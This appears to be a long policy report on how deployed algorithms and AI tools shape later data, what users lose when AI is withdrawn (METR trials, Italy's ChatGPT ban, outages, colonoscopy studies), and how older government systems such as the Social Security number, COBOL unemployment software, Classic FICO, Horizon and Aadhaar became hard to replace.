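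Both studies are simulations, and drug offences are close to the worst case because people rarely report them to the police, whereas burglary victims usually do call. There is much less evidence from the field. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which officers followed an algorithm's map on some days and a human analyst's on others. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded a company that sold such software, and the trial was not designed to show what happens after years of retraining. The analysts also worked from police data, so both maps could have been skewed in the same way.

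### Two measurements in the field

Search engines provide some of the clearest evidence that a ranking can change behaviour. Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Moritz Hardt (2024), in *An Engine Not a Camera*, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that quietly rearranged some of their search results at random. Using tens of thousands of clicks, they compared how people responded to the same kind of result in different positions. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced its clicks by roughly 40 per cent.

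A search engine that treated clicks as a measure of quality would therefore partly be measuring the effect of its own ranking. The volunteers were not a random sample of the public, but the effect is far too large to come from a few unusual users. The researchers didn't need Google's permission or data, so regulators could use the same method on other services that people reach through a browser, even if the company refused to cooperate.

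A deployed predictor can have only a weak effect on the data used to judge it, as in Wisconsin's schools. Since the early 2010s, the state's early-warning model has labelled pupils whose risk of not finishing high school is above a certain threshold. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Juan Perdomo, Tolani Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly a decade of its data to compare pupils just above and just below the threshold, who were almost the same except for the label.

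The model was good at ranking pupils by risk, but the label raised graduation rates by a few per cent at most, and the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. They argued that the state could direct help just as efficiently by choosing schools and districts with low graduation rates, without a prediction for each child.

This is somewhat reassuring for auditors. If a model barely affects graduation, they can use the resulting records to test its accuracy fairly, and abolishing it would probably change later data very little. But the state may have been getting little benefit from the money it spent on the model.

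The two cases probably differ because more has to happen between a prediction and its effect in one than in the other. When a search engine puts a link at the top of the page, people click on it. A school's prediction has an effect only if a member of staff notices the label, has time to act and knows of something that works. In the Welsh trial, staff logged in to the software only about eight times per practice, mostly to print lists of patients. An agency that wants to know how badly its model has altered the records could start by finding out how often anyone acts on the model's predictions.

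### Language models trained on generated text

An editorial published with Vaid's study, which ACP Internist summarises, compared the damage from retraining to *model collapse* in language models, but the two have different causes. In the hospital simulation, the data changed because doctors acted on predictions. Language models can deteriorate even if nobody acts on their output, because each model learns from a finite sample of the previous one's output and copies its errors.

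Ilia Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next one, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. But when they kept 10 per cent of the original text in every round, the model got only slightly worse.

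Most developers would not throw away their old data in any case. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data each round with adding new generated data to everything collected so far. In their simplest mathematical model, replacement adds the same amount of error every time, so ten rounds produce ten units. If the data accumulate, the total is at most

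1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.65 units, however many rounds there are. Their experiments with language and image models agreed: performance deteriorated with replacement but not with accumulation.

Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and colleagues replied in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a very small, fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This does not really contradict the more hopeful result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who use "collapse" for a model that keeps getting worse, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it for one that stops getting better. A developer could avoid collapse in Gerstgrasser's sense and still pay for more data that doesn't improve the model.

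Hardt's 2026 analysis supports the hopeful view, provided every round of training includes some new human text. Experience so far supports it too. Language models have kept improving through 2026 while generated text has spread across the web, helped by developers who filter their data and deliberately train on generated text they have checked, such as solutions to mathematical problems. The spiral into nonsense now looks like a result of an unrealistic experiment. It is less clear whether models are slowly losing rare material, such as unusual turns of phrase or facts that only a few people ever wrote down. Such a loss would barely change average benchmark scores.

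## Experiments on taking AI away from its users

Researchers can find out what users would lose from a ban on an AI tool by taking the tool away from some people. Some have done this with paid volunteers. Others have used a ban in Italy, a US export order and hundreds of service outages.

The results need careful interpretation because people can object to losing a tool for different reasons. Suppose an agency takes a drafting assistant away from its officers. They may complain because they liked it, yet write letters as well and as fast as before. They may slow down for two weeks while they get used to the old templates again. Or they may no longer be able to write good letters, a problem that will last until the agency retrains them or hires someone else. Complaints can matter politically, and a temporary slowdown costs money, but only a lasting loss of ability makes withdrawal permanently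 harder.

### METR's two trials

The AI evaluator METR ran the best-known of these experiments. Between February and June 2025 it paid experienced open-source programmers $150 an hour to work on their own projects. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly allowed AI on some and forbade it on others. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the programmers believed AI had made them more productive.

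In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published these estimates:

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

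Both of the later intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped people up, and by more than these estimates, but it calls the data unreliable for measuring how much. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason.

Keeping tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47 per cent. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, AI seems to save no time.

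METR names other problems too. It had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Programmers who used AI agents often did unrelated work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some programmers didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

Fifty-seven people took part when METR repeated its study, and METR judged that refusals and missing tasks affected only a minority of developers and tasks. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) overstated the problem by reporting that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to take part. The refusals and missing tasks still mattered because the missing people and tasks were probably the ones for which AI helped most.

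Someone who turns down $50 an hour rather than work without AI clearly likes the tool, but may still be able to do the work without it. In the first trial, people liked tools that slowed them down. Neither trial could show much about lasting effects, because METR allowed or forbade AI one task at a time, and nobody had to go without it for months at a time.

METR listed several ways to continue, including shorter trials with higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each person to work entirely with or without AI. In May 2026 it also published a survey of 349 technical workers (the figure comes from O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*). According to METR, respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR doubts the size of these numbers. Its own staff, who knew that people had overestimated the benefit before, gave the lowest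 estimates of any group.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. ChatGPT stayed available in neighbouring countries, which gave economists a comparison group that people had not chosen to join.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before and the four after Italy banned ChatGPT. Overall output did not change significantly, though Italians resolved fewer bug reports and requests. Less experienced Italian users became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working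 days of the ban. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they were slow to correct.

An earlier version of the same paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that programmers became 50 per cent less likely to release software in the first two working days after the ban, and then recovered. The 2024 paper replaces that version and does not report this fall among its main results, so the 50 per cent figure is a poor basis for estimating the harm a ban would do.

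Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Code*, which followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. It found that Italian output fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban, then returned to normal. The fall was 15.2 per cent among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently.

Bonabi and colleagues found a fall of about 8 per cent in the first week, which covers the same days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change, so the longer period does not explain the disagreement. The two teams used different comparison countries, measures of output, and definitions of novice and experienced users. Until someone works out which of these choices matters, it is unclear whether novices lost or gained from the ban.

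Bonabi and colleagues also write that novices had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. But in their estimates, no group's output in those weeks differed significantly from its level before the ban, so the evidence of lasting damage is weak.

Many Italians also got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Google searches for virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, both of which can hide the country a user is in. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, stayed available throughout. A stricter ban might have disrupted work more. A ban today might too, because people now give ChatGPT much more of their work than they did then, when it was only four months old.

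Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously than programmers did. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Shares in the Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could most easily do or assist fell about 9 per cent behind those of less exposed companies. The shares of the more exposed companies had not noticeably recovered two months after ChatGPT returned. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

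A month without ChatGPT is very unlikely to explain a 9 per cent loss in share value by itself. If a company is worth 20 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit lowers its value by only 0.4 per cent. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had lost confidence in how Italy would regulate AI in the long run. If so, the loss mostly reflects fear of later restrictions. A regulator might reduce that fear by saying clearly what a company must do to get a ban lifted.

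*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), by the same researchers, found that the ban did harm some office work. Financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and the ban also made forecasts less accurate. Large firms often forbid staff to use personal VPNs, so analysts may have found the ban harder to avoid than independent programmers did.

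### Losing one model, or losing AI for a day

A ban on a single model may harm users very little if they can switch to a similar one. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut all customers off from it for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used only an older model, Opus 4.8.

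Most of the 297 switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. The share of their code changes merged into a project within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3). They submitted about as many changes as before. When Fable 5 came back, they named it in only 27 per cent of their changes, down from 82 per cent in the three days before the suspension.

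This fits the earlier prediction that regulators will find it easier to withdraw one model than a whole category. However, it is a mild test, because nobody can become very dependent on a model in three days. Hua's measure would also miss most differences in quality, since over 90 per cent of these programmers' changes went into a project anyway, usually because the programmers approved the changes themselves.

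Outages take away more of the alternatives, but only briefly. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 709 outages lasting between one hour and one day that affected developers at 17 AI companies. He then studied people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain that records when someone releases a program and when it trades.

On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67 per cent of its usual level. It was 66 per cent two days later and seemed to rebound the day after that, although the rise could be due to chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal. Programs that were already running traded as usual.

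The traders needed AI to write new software but not to run their existing software, so a ban on coding assistants would affect them gradually, as their programs went out of date. An agency that switched off a fraud score would have to process the next claim without it.

Outages are also a poor guide to permanent withdrawal because people expect the service to return. They can put off a task until AI is back, which would make no sense if it were gone for good. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in a study of ten frequent users in South Korea who gave up language models for four working days. Some postponed work until the study was over. Others accepted lower standards. One graduate student, for example, stopped polishing emails in English to a professor.

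The ten participants also reported benefits. They said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own, and some found that colleagues gave more useful help than a chatbot. Oh et al. interpret the difficulties as a sign that people had arranged their work around AI, not that they had lost skill. That seems plausible over four days, but a study of ten people with no comparison group cannot show whether it is right.

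Some of the benefit of AI may even remain after users lose access to it. Wu cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues which found that customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down, which suggests they had learned from it.

### Whether skills disappear

The most worrying evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

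If the fall is real, then in about 6 of every 100 patients, doctors missed growths that they would previously have found. But the study did not assign patients at random, so those examined without AI in the later months may have differed from the earlier ones.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. The figures show how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

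| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' true rate after the removal could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 23 to 31 per cent. A decline as steep as the Polish one would have taken them to about 21 per cent, so the trial is evidence against a lasting loss of that size, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The evidence on inexperienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

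Pedersen and colleagues point out that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. People may pay less attention while they are used to having help and recover once they know it is gone. The Norwegian design is closer to the situation a regulator would create by banning AI.

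The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from AI, so they may never have relied on it. A tool that helps experts a lot could harm their skills more.

### People who never learned the work

The doctors in both studies already knew how to do colonoscopies without AI. People who have used AI from the start have no earlier skill to recover. One student in Oh's study had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, doubted it was possible, and didn't much want to learn.

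Experiments on learning have had mixed results. Bonabi and colleagues cite one by Bastani and colleagues (2024), in which learners who practised with a language model did worse in a later exam without it than learners who had never had it. They also cite a laboratory study by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which students' coding improved with a language model, but they got little better at finding and correcting errors. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI in early training improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

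Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian programmers took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the ban, a result that barely meets the weakest usual standard of statistical significance. They count this as lost learning. But someone can publish code in a new language by copying it from ChatGPT without being able to read it, so the drop could instead mean that programmers had been learning less before the ban than it seemed.

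How much people learn from an AI tool probably depends a great deal on how it helps them. A beginner who sees the AI mark a growth is shown at once what to look for, while a student who copies a finished answer may learn almost nothing. An employer could find out whether new staff are learning by giving them some tasks without AI from their first month.

These experiments also leave out staff turnover. Even if no officer at the invented benefits agency forgot how to screen claims by hand, the agency lost that skill when those officers left. A study that follows the same people for a few weeks or months would not detect this loss.

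## Older government technologies that proved hard to replace

Governments have relied on some older technologies for so long that the people who chose them have retired. Their histories can show what decades of use do to an institution, which experiments that take AI away for a few weeks cannot. None of the five technologies described here is AI in today's sense, and only one, a credit score, makes predictions. But officials or judges tried to limit or replace each of them after its use had spread.

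### The Social Security number

The US government created the Social Security number in 1936 to track workers' earnings so it could calculate their pensions. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (Puckett, 2009) describes it as now a nearly universal identifier. Americans get one at birth, agencies use it to find people in their files, and businesses use it to track people's finances. In *How Social Security Numbers Became A Form Of National Identification* (Smith and Malone, 2018), Puckett says that nobody had intended this wider use.

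Even in 1936, the Social Security number had to fit older systems. The Social Security Board first proposed a mixture of letters and digits. The US Employment Service, which had already given nine-digit numbers to about 12 million people, objected, and the Board ended up using nine digits too.

In 1943 President Roosevelt told federal agencies to use the Social Security number whenever they needed a new way to identify people, and the tax authority adopted it in the 1960s. Each new user made the number more useful to the next because, as Jabine explains in *Properties of the Social Security Number*, two sets of records are much easier to match if both contain the same number. A bank that invented its own number could not use it to match its records with tax files. Thousands of organisations therefore had a practical reason to keep using the Social Security number, and nobody needed to lobby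 for it.

By 1970 the government was worried enough about the Social Security number to set up a task force. Critics feared that organisations would use the number to link records about people throughout their lives. In the Privacy Act of 1974, Congress barred government agencies from denying people a benefit because they refused to give their number. But it exempted agencies whose rules had already required the number before 1975. Exempting existing uses from a new rule is called *grandfathering*. By then the number was 38 years old, and many of its most important users were exempt. The restriction didn't cover private businesses.

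Ailsa Chang, the radio host who introduced Smith and Malone's report, called the Social Security number hard to remember and easy to steal. Congress has removed it from some places. For example, a 2015 law made Medicare take it off its cards. This protects people who lose a card, but many other organisations still hold the number. In 2026 it is still used for its original purpose and for most of those added later.

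### Unemployment payments in 2020

Every US state once ran its unemployment insurance on software written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) counts 22 states that had moved to something newer by 2020.

The old systems worked well enough in ordinary years. Before the pandemic, states that used COBOL had a smaller share of claims delayed by more than 70 days than other states. They ran into trouble in March 2020, when claims surged and Congress changed the rules. Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had been extending for 50 years. That year it rejected more than 250,000 claims, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and a person had to sort out each one. The unit responsible grew from 16 people to 140, but in June the state was still working through claims from March. Several states looked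 for COBOL programmers, some of whom came out of retirement to help, but there weren't enough.

Navarrete compared credit and debit card spending in the two groups of states before and after 13 March 2020. Through the end of the year, spending fell by 2.8 percentage points more in the COBOL states. The share of claims delayed by over 70 days also rose by 2.1 percentage points more there. These delays could plausibly explain part of the larger drop in spending, since Gelman, Orlando and Patki found in *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption* that people waiting for unemployment benefits cut their spending by about half of the income they had lost.

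Navarrete estimates that the old systems lowered US output by at least $40 billion. This figure is rough, and a 2024 version of the same research put it at $105 billion or more. The comparison between states also has weaknesses. COBOL states were more likely to vote Democratic, and people there were more cautious about Covid, so they might have shopped less no matter how quickly their benefits arrived. Navarrete adjusts for each state's Republican vote in 2016, but this accounts for differences in caution only to the extent that they matched party lines. COBOL is also a stand-in for everything else that was outdated about these systems, such as websites that didn't work on a phone, so a state that had merely translated its code into Java might have done no better.

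The delays in the official records probably understate the harm, because those records cover only people who managed to file a claim. Navarrete finds some signs that people in COBOL states gave up before filing.

The software, which state employees had written decades earlier, also affected what Congress could enact. Legislators wanted to replace a larger share of each person's lost wages and had the money and votes to do it, but an adviser to the Speaker of the House told Navarrete that reprogramming the state systems would have taken too long. Congress settled for a cruder policy that added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit. Someone who had earned $500 a week and qualified for $250 in ordinary benefits would now get $850. Most recipients received more than their old jobs had paid.

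Hardly anyone defended keeping COBOL in state unemployment systems. Before the pandemic, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that some states lacked money for a new system or struggled to run it alongside the old one. States with more generous benefits were no more likely to have modernised. In 2021 Congress set aside $2 billion to improve unemployment systems, then took half of it back in 2023, after the emergency had passed.

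### A credit score that the rules required

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-backed companies that buy home loans from American lenders. For decades they required a credit score from a single model, Classic FICO, whenever a borrower had one. A lender that preferred another score would still have needed Classic FICO to sell them the loan.

*Credit Scores* (2026), from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates the two companies, describes attempts to change this requirement. The agency asked for comments on it in 2017. In 2018 Congress told the agency to set up a process for approving other models, and it finished the rule for that process in 2019. In 2022 it approved two newer models, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, which can use data such as rent payments. The agency considers both better at predicting default.

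Lenders were supposed to start supplying both new scores, but the date kept changing. A survey on the timetable drew nearly a thousand responses, many about the need for more data and better coordination between agencies. In January 2025 the FHFA dropped its target of late 2025 "in response to industry feedback" and set no new date. Six months later it changed the plan to let lenders choose between VantageScore 4.0 and the old score.

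FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) announced in April that the move to new credit score models had begun, and described them as the first new ones for mortgages in decades. Orrick's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, and FHA announce new credit score models* (2026) reports that the Federal Housing Administration, which insures home loans, is allowing them too. At first only 21 lenders could take part, according to MBA NewsLink's *Breaking Advocacy Update*. All approved lenders have been able to use VantageScore 4.0 since September. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do not yet accept FICO 10T. The FHFA expects to retire Classic FICO eventually but has not said when.

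Eight years after the law, lenders can choose to use one of the two approved replacements for Classic FICO. Classic FICO lasted because many businesses had built their software, prices and habits around it and wanted more time, without anyone having to show that it was the better model. Even the upfront fees that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge needed adjusting to line up across the two scores.

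To help the industry compare models, the two companies published the scores the new ones would have given tens of millions of past loans. Most agencies could offer much less evidence about a rival to their own system. But like other lending records, the data leave out people who never got a loan, including those whose Classic FICO score was too low. If the new models are better mainly at recognising reliable borrowers whom the old one underrated, much of the improvement could easily be missing from these data.

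The credit score is easier to replace than the Social Security number because two companies and their regulator control the rule about credit scores, while the Social Security number has thousands of independent users. Once the FHFA was ready, it could open the market to every approved lender with one announcement.

### Horizon

The British Post Office has more than 11,500 branches, many of them run by self-employed sub-postmasters. It uses Horizon, a system from the Japanese company Fujitsu, to handle the branches' sales and accounts. Stotles' *The Fujitsu Post Office Contract* (2026) traces Horizon to a 1996 swipe-card project, which officials rescued against the advice of IT specialists. Computer Weekly reports that a working group knew of serious problems in June 1999 but ruled out any delay.

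The Post Office's Horizon system sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 sub-postmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting. Computer Weekly writes that its investigators were so sure of the sub-postmasters' guilt that they did not look into the alleged IT faults. The evidence came from Horizon itself, and each conviction made it look as though the system was catching thieves. Parliament overturned the convictions in 2024. A public inquiry concluded in 2025 that a number of employees knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors (quoted in Jones 2025, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*). Nation.Cymru puts compensation so far at about £1.5 billion.

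The Post Office still uses Horizon, although it decided to replace the system well before the scandal became widely known. BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon* reports how much it has since spent to keep using the system. The table also draws on The Stack for the attempted move to the cloud, Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation* for the cost of the in-house system, and TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* for what followed.

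| Plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| IBM builds a replacement (contract from 2014) | The Post Office ended it in 2016 at a cost of £40 million and extended Fujitsu's contract for £107 million |
| Move Horizon to a cloud provider (2022) | The Post Office met technical problems it could not afford to solve and went back to Fujitsu's data centres |
| Build a new system in-house for £200 million by March 2024 | Estimates rose to as much as £2 billion, and the Post Office gave up the plan |
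| Buy from outside suppliers for about £492 million (from 2025) | The Post Office had signed all the suppliers by August 2026 |

The latest extension of Fujitsu's Horizon contract runs to March 2027 and costs about £41 million. According to Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), no other company could take over sooner because Horizon combines five systems, covering banking, mail, retail, government and financial services, and is written in outdated languages. The Post Office also lacked the rights to the core software, as Asian Trader notes, so it could not change or replace it without Fujitsu. A minister told the House of Lords that the Post Office was "unfortunately, still dependent" on Horizon, and that removing Fujitsu at once would mean closing every local post office.

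The Post Office's contract was originally worth about £847 million and has now reached £2.48 billion. Procurement law allows such an extension if it adds less than half of the original value. The Post Office could easily meet that test, since one more year adds under 5 per cent. But the test applies to each extension separately, so it does little to limit the contract's total value.

By the end, hardly anyone was defending Horizon. A national scandal had turned the public, Parliament and the Post Office against it, and the Post Office wanted to leave. Yet in July 2024 Walton, who ran the account at Fujitsu, complained in a letter that the Post Office was trying to arrange an extension instead of planning its exit. Fujitsu earned money from every extra year, but it didn't need to lobby for one because the Post Office's dependence on Horizon was enough to keep it running.

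The Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* reports that the consultancy Accenture will take over the daily running of Horizon while it helps to build the successor. The Post Office has agreed a handover in summer 2027 to end Fujitsu's contract, so Horizon will probably remain in use after Fujitsu, its current supplier, leaves.

The Post Office may already be developing a new dependency on Accenture. In February 2026 it gave the company other IT work worth £54 million without a tender, saying that Accenture's tools were deeply embedded in Post Office operations and too poorly documented for another supplier to take over. The Post Office did not answer when The Stack asked about lock-in.

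### Aadhaar in the Supreme Court

India began issuing Aadhaar numbers, 12-digit IDs tied to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, in 2010. The government mainly wanted to stop welfare payments from going to fake or duplicate claimants, but it soon also connected the numbers to tax records, bank accounts and mobile phones. Parliament did not pass a law governing the system until 2016.

K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged India's Aadhaar identity programme in 2012, when well under half of Indians had enrolled. In 2013 the Supreme Court ordered that nobody should suffer for not having an Aadhaar number while the case continued. Enrolment went on during the case, and when the court ruled in September 2018, more than 1.2 billion people were in the database.

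Four of the five judges upheld most of the Aadhaar system. Justice A. K. Sikri's majority opinion rested largely on the programme's purpose and the limited data it collected, arguments that would apply equally to a small programme. Scale did matter to his argument about people who lost benefits because the system failed to recognise them. He put the failure rate at 0.232 per cent and reasoned that shelving Aadhaar for their sake would harm the more than 99 per cent for whom it worked and bring back the old leakage and corruption.

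That comparison would have been different in 2012, when the judges would have been weighing a mostly unbuilt system against the ration cards people already had. By 2018 hundreds of millions of people were collecting benefits through Aadhaar, so abolishing it had become the disruptive choice. The system's scale could also have been an argument against keeping it, since 0.232 per cent of 1.2 billion people is about 2.8 million.

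Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, who dissented, would have struck down the whole law, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill to avoid needing the upper house's consent. He refused to accept any rate of failure in welfare payments and cited official figures showing far higher rates in some states. He evidently thought a court could undo even a system of this size if it allowed for a transition. Under his remedy, the government would have had to stop using the data at once, keep it for a year, and destroy it if Parliament had not passed a proper law by then.

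Enrolment did not protect every use of Aadhaar. The majority barred private companies from demanding it and ended the compulsory link to bank accounts and mobile phones. Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again in 2019 if customers agreed, and rules issued in 2025 let more private businesses use it. The number remains central to Indian welfare in 2026.

### Losing the people who understand the system

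Fujitsu's staff knew how Horizon worked, and the Post Office's staff mostly did not. Mullins (2026), in *From Customer to Hostage*, argues that the US government has put itself in the Post Office's position by treating technology as something to buy, like pencils or office furniture.

In Mullins's account, this began in the 1970s and 1980s, as more people came to believe that private companies could do most things better. The Clinton administration then let agencies buy technology separately and gave commercial vendors very favourable terms. It also wrote into law the idea that agencies should consider outsourcing any work that was not "inherently governmental". The federal government now spends at least $100 billion a year on IT.

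The kind of software the agency was buying made things worse. An *enterprise system* is a single product that runs an organisation's main functions, such as accounts, staffing and supplies. Installing one takes so much time and money that it is worthwhile only if the whole organisation changes how it works to fit the system. Switching to another product is then very hard, and the agency needs consultants to keep everything connected.

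In 2004 the US Air Force hired Oracle and the Computer Sciences Corporation to transform its logistics with a new software system. It cancelled the project eight years later, after spending $1 billion, and gave up an estimated $8 billion in future benefits. A Senate report blamed the Air Force for ignoring methods that had worked in the private sector. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, found that, more fundamentally, the people in charge "had insufficient expertise in what they were buying".

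The invented benefits agency had lost the officers who could screen claims by hand. An agency that has outsourced its technical work also lacks people who can judge a supplier's offer, check its bills or tell whether a warning that leaving is dangerous is true. It then hires consultants to make these judgments, and its own staff learn even less. A legislature deciding whether to drop a system may find that everyone who understands it works for the vendor.

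Mullins contrasts this with banks. In 2007 the consultancy McKinsey found that the best-performing banks outsourced only selected work and spent less on outsourced IT than the others. This fits the argument, although banks already good at technology would also have had less reason to outsource it.

Hiring more engineers might not have saved the Air Force project. The same institute thought that perhaps "nobody in the world" knew how long such a large system would take or what it would cost. The Post Office tried to build a replacement for Horizon in-house, and the estimated cost rose tenfold. In-house experts might be most valuable before a project starts, when they can refuse to begin something that big. This fits Collingridge's distrust of large units and long lead times, whoever was in charge of them.

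### Free upgrades and one-dollar AI

A supplier can also create dependency by giving its product away. In the early 2020s, after a series of cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran, the Biden administration asked technology companies to help protect the government. Dudley (2026) recounts in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* that Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. ProPublica, the newsroom where Dudley works, had reported in 2024 that the upgrade was free only for a limited time, and that agencies that had installed it then began to pay because moving to a competitor would have been expensive and disruptive.

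Dudley compares this with the agreements that the Trump administration announced in 2025 to give federal agencies cheap access to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered a year's access to its chatbot for a dollar, and Google charged less than 50 cents per agency.

Such prices make sense for a supplier that expects agencies to stay. Suppose an agency with 10,000 employees gets an assistant for a dollar for the first year, when the normal price is $240 per employee per year. The supplier gives up $2.4 million. If switching to another product would then cost the agency $3 million, the supplier can recover the whole discount the following year by charging double, and staying would still cost the agency $600,000 less than leaving. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a government had to pay buyers to overcome a rival's lead, whereas here the supplier pays to create a lead early, when it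 is still cheap to do so.

A token price also removes an ordinary check. An agency that wants to spend $2.4 million normally has to explain what it needs and compare several offers. Few officials would do that for a $1 purchase, and by the time the agency is charged the full price, thousands of employees may be using the product every day.

The Microsoft case is only partly comparable, because agencies had to build the security upgrade into their networks, whereas an employee can switch chatbots in an afternoon. The programmers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 switched to an older model with little apparent loss, though they had used it for only three days. Several AI companies also made near-free offers at the same time, so an agency could try more than one and keep them competing. The risk seems much greater once an agency has connected one company's model to its case files and built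 its procedures around how that model behaves. Before then, while the supplier is keen to win its business, the agency can still get the later price and the terms for leaving in writing.

### Survivors, and the cost of rewriting old code

These technologies are well known because they lasted. Governments have also abandoned many systems, including some algorithms they had used only briefly, so these five survivors are weak evidence of how often deployment leads to lock-in. COBOL gives a fairer count because every state started with it. By 2020, 22 states had stopped using it, though this took them decades.

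Some of the five also lasted partly because they worked. The Social Security number works well for tracking earnings. The COBOL systems paid most claims on time until 2020, so a state judging its system by an ordinary year would have had little reason to replace it. Nobody could change these systems quickly, but that became obvious only when a quick change was needed. Horizon is the clearest case of lock-in among the five, because its owner decided to replace it, tried several times and failed.

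Old programs are expensive to replace partly because few people can still read them, and cheap AI coding may now reduce that problem. An AI coding agent can go through 8.6 million lines of COBOL, explain what they do, write tests and draft a modern version. If that works reliably, states that could not afford a new system in 2013 may now be able to.

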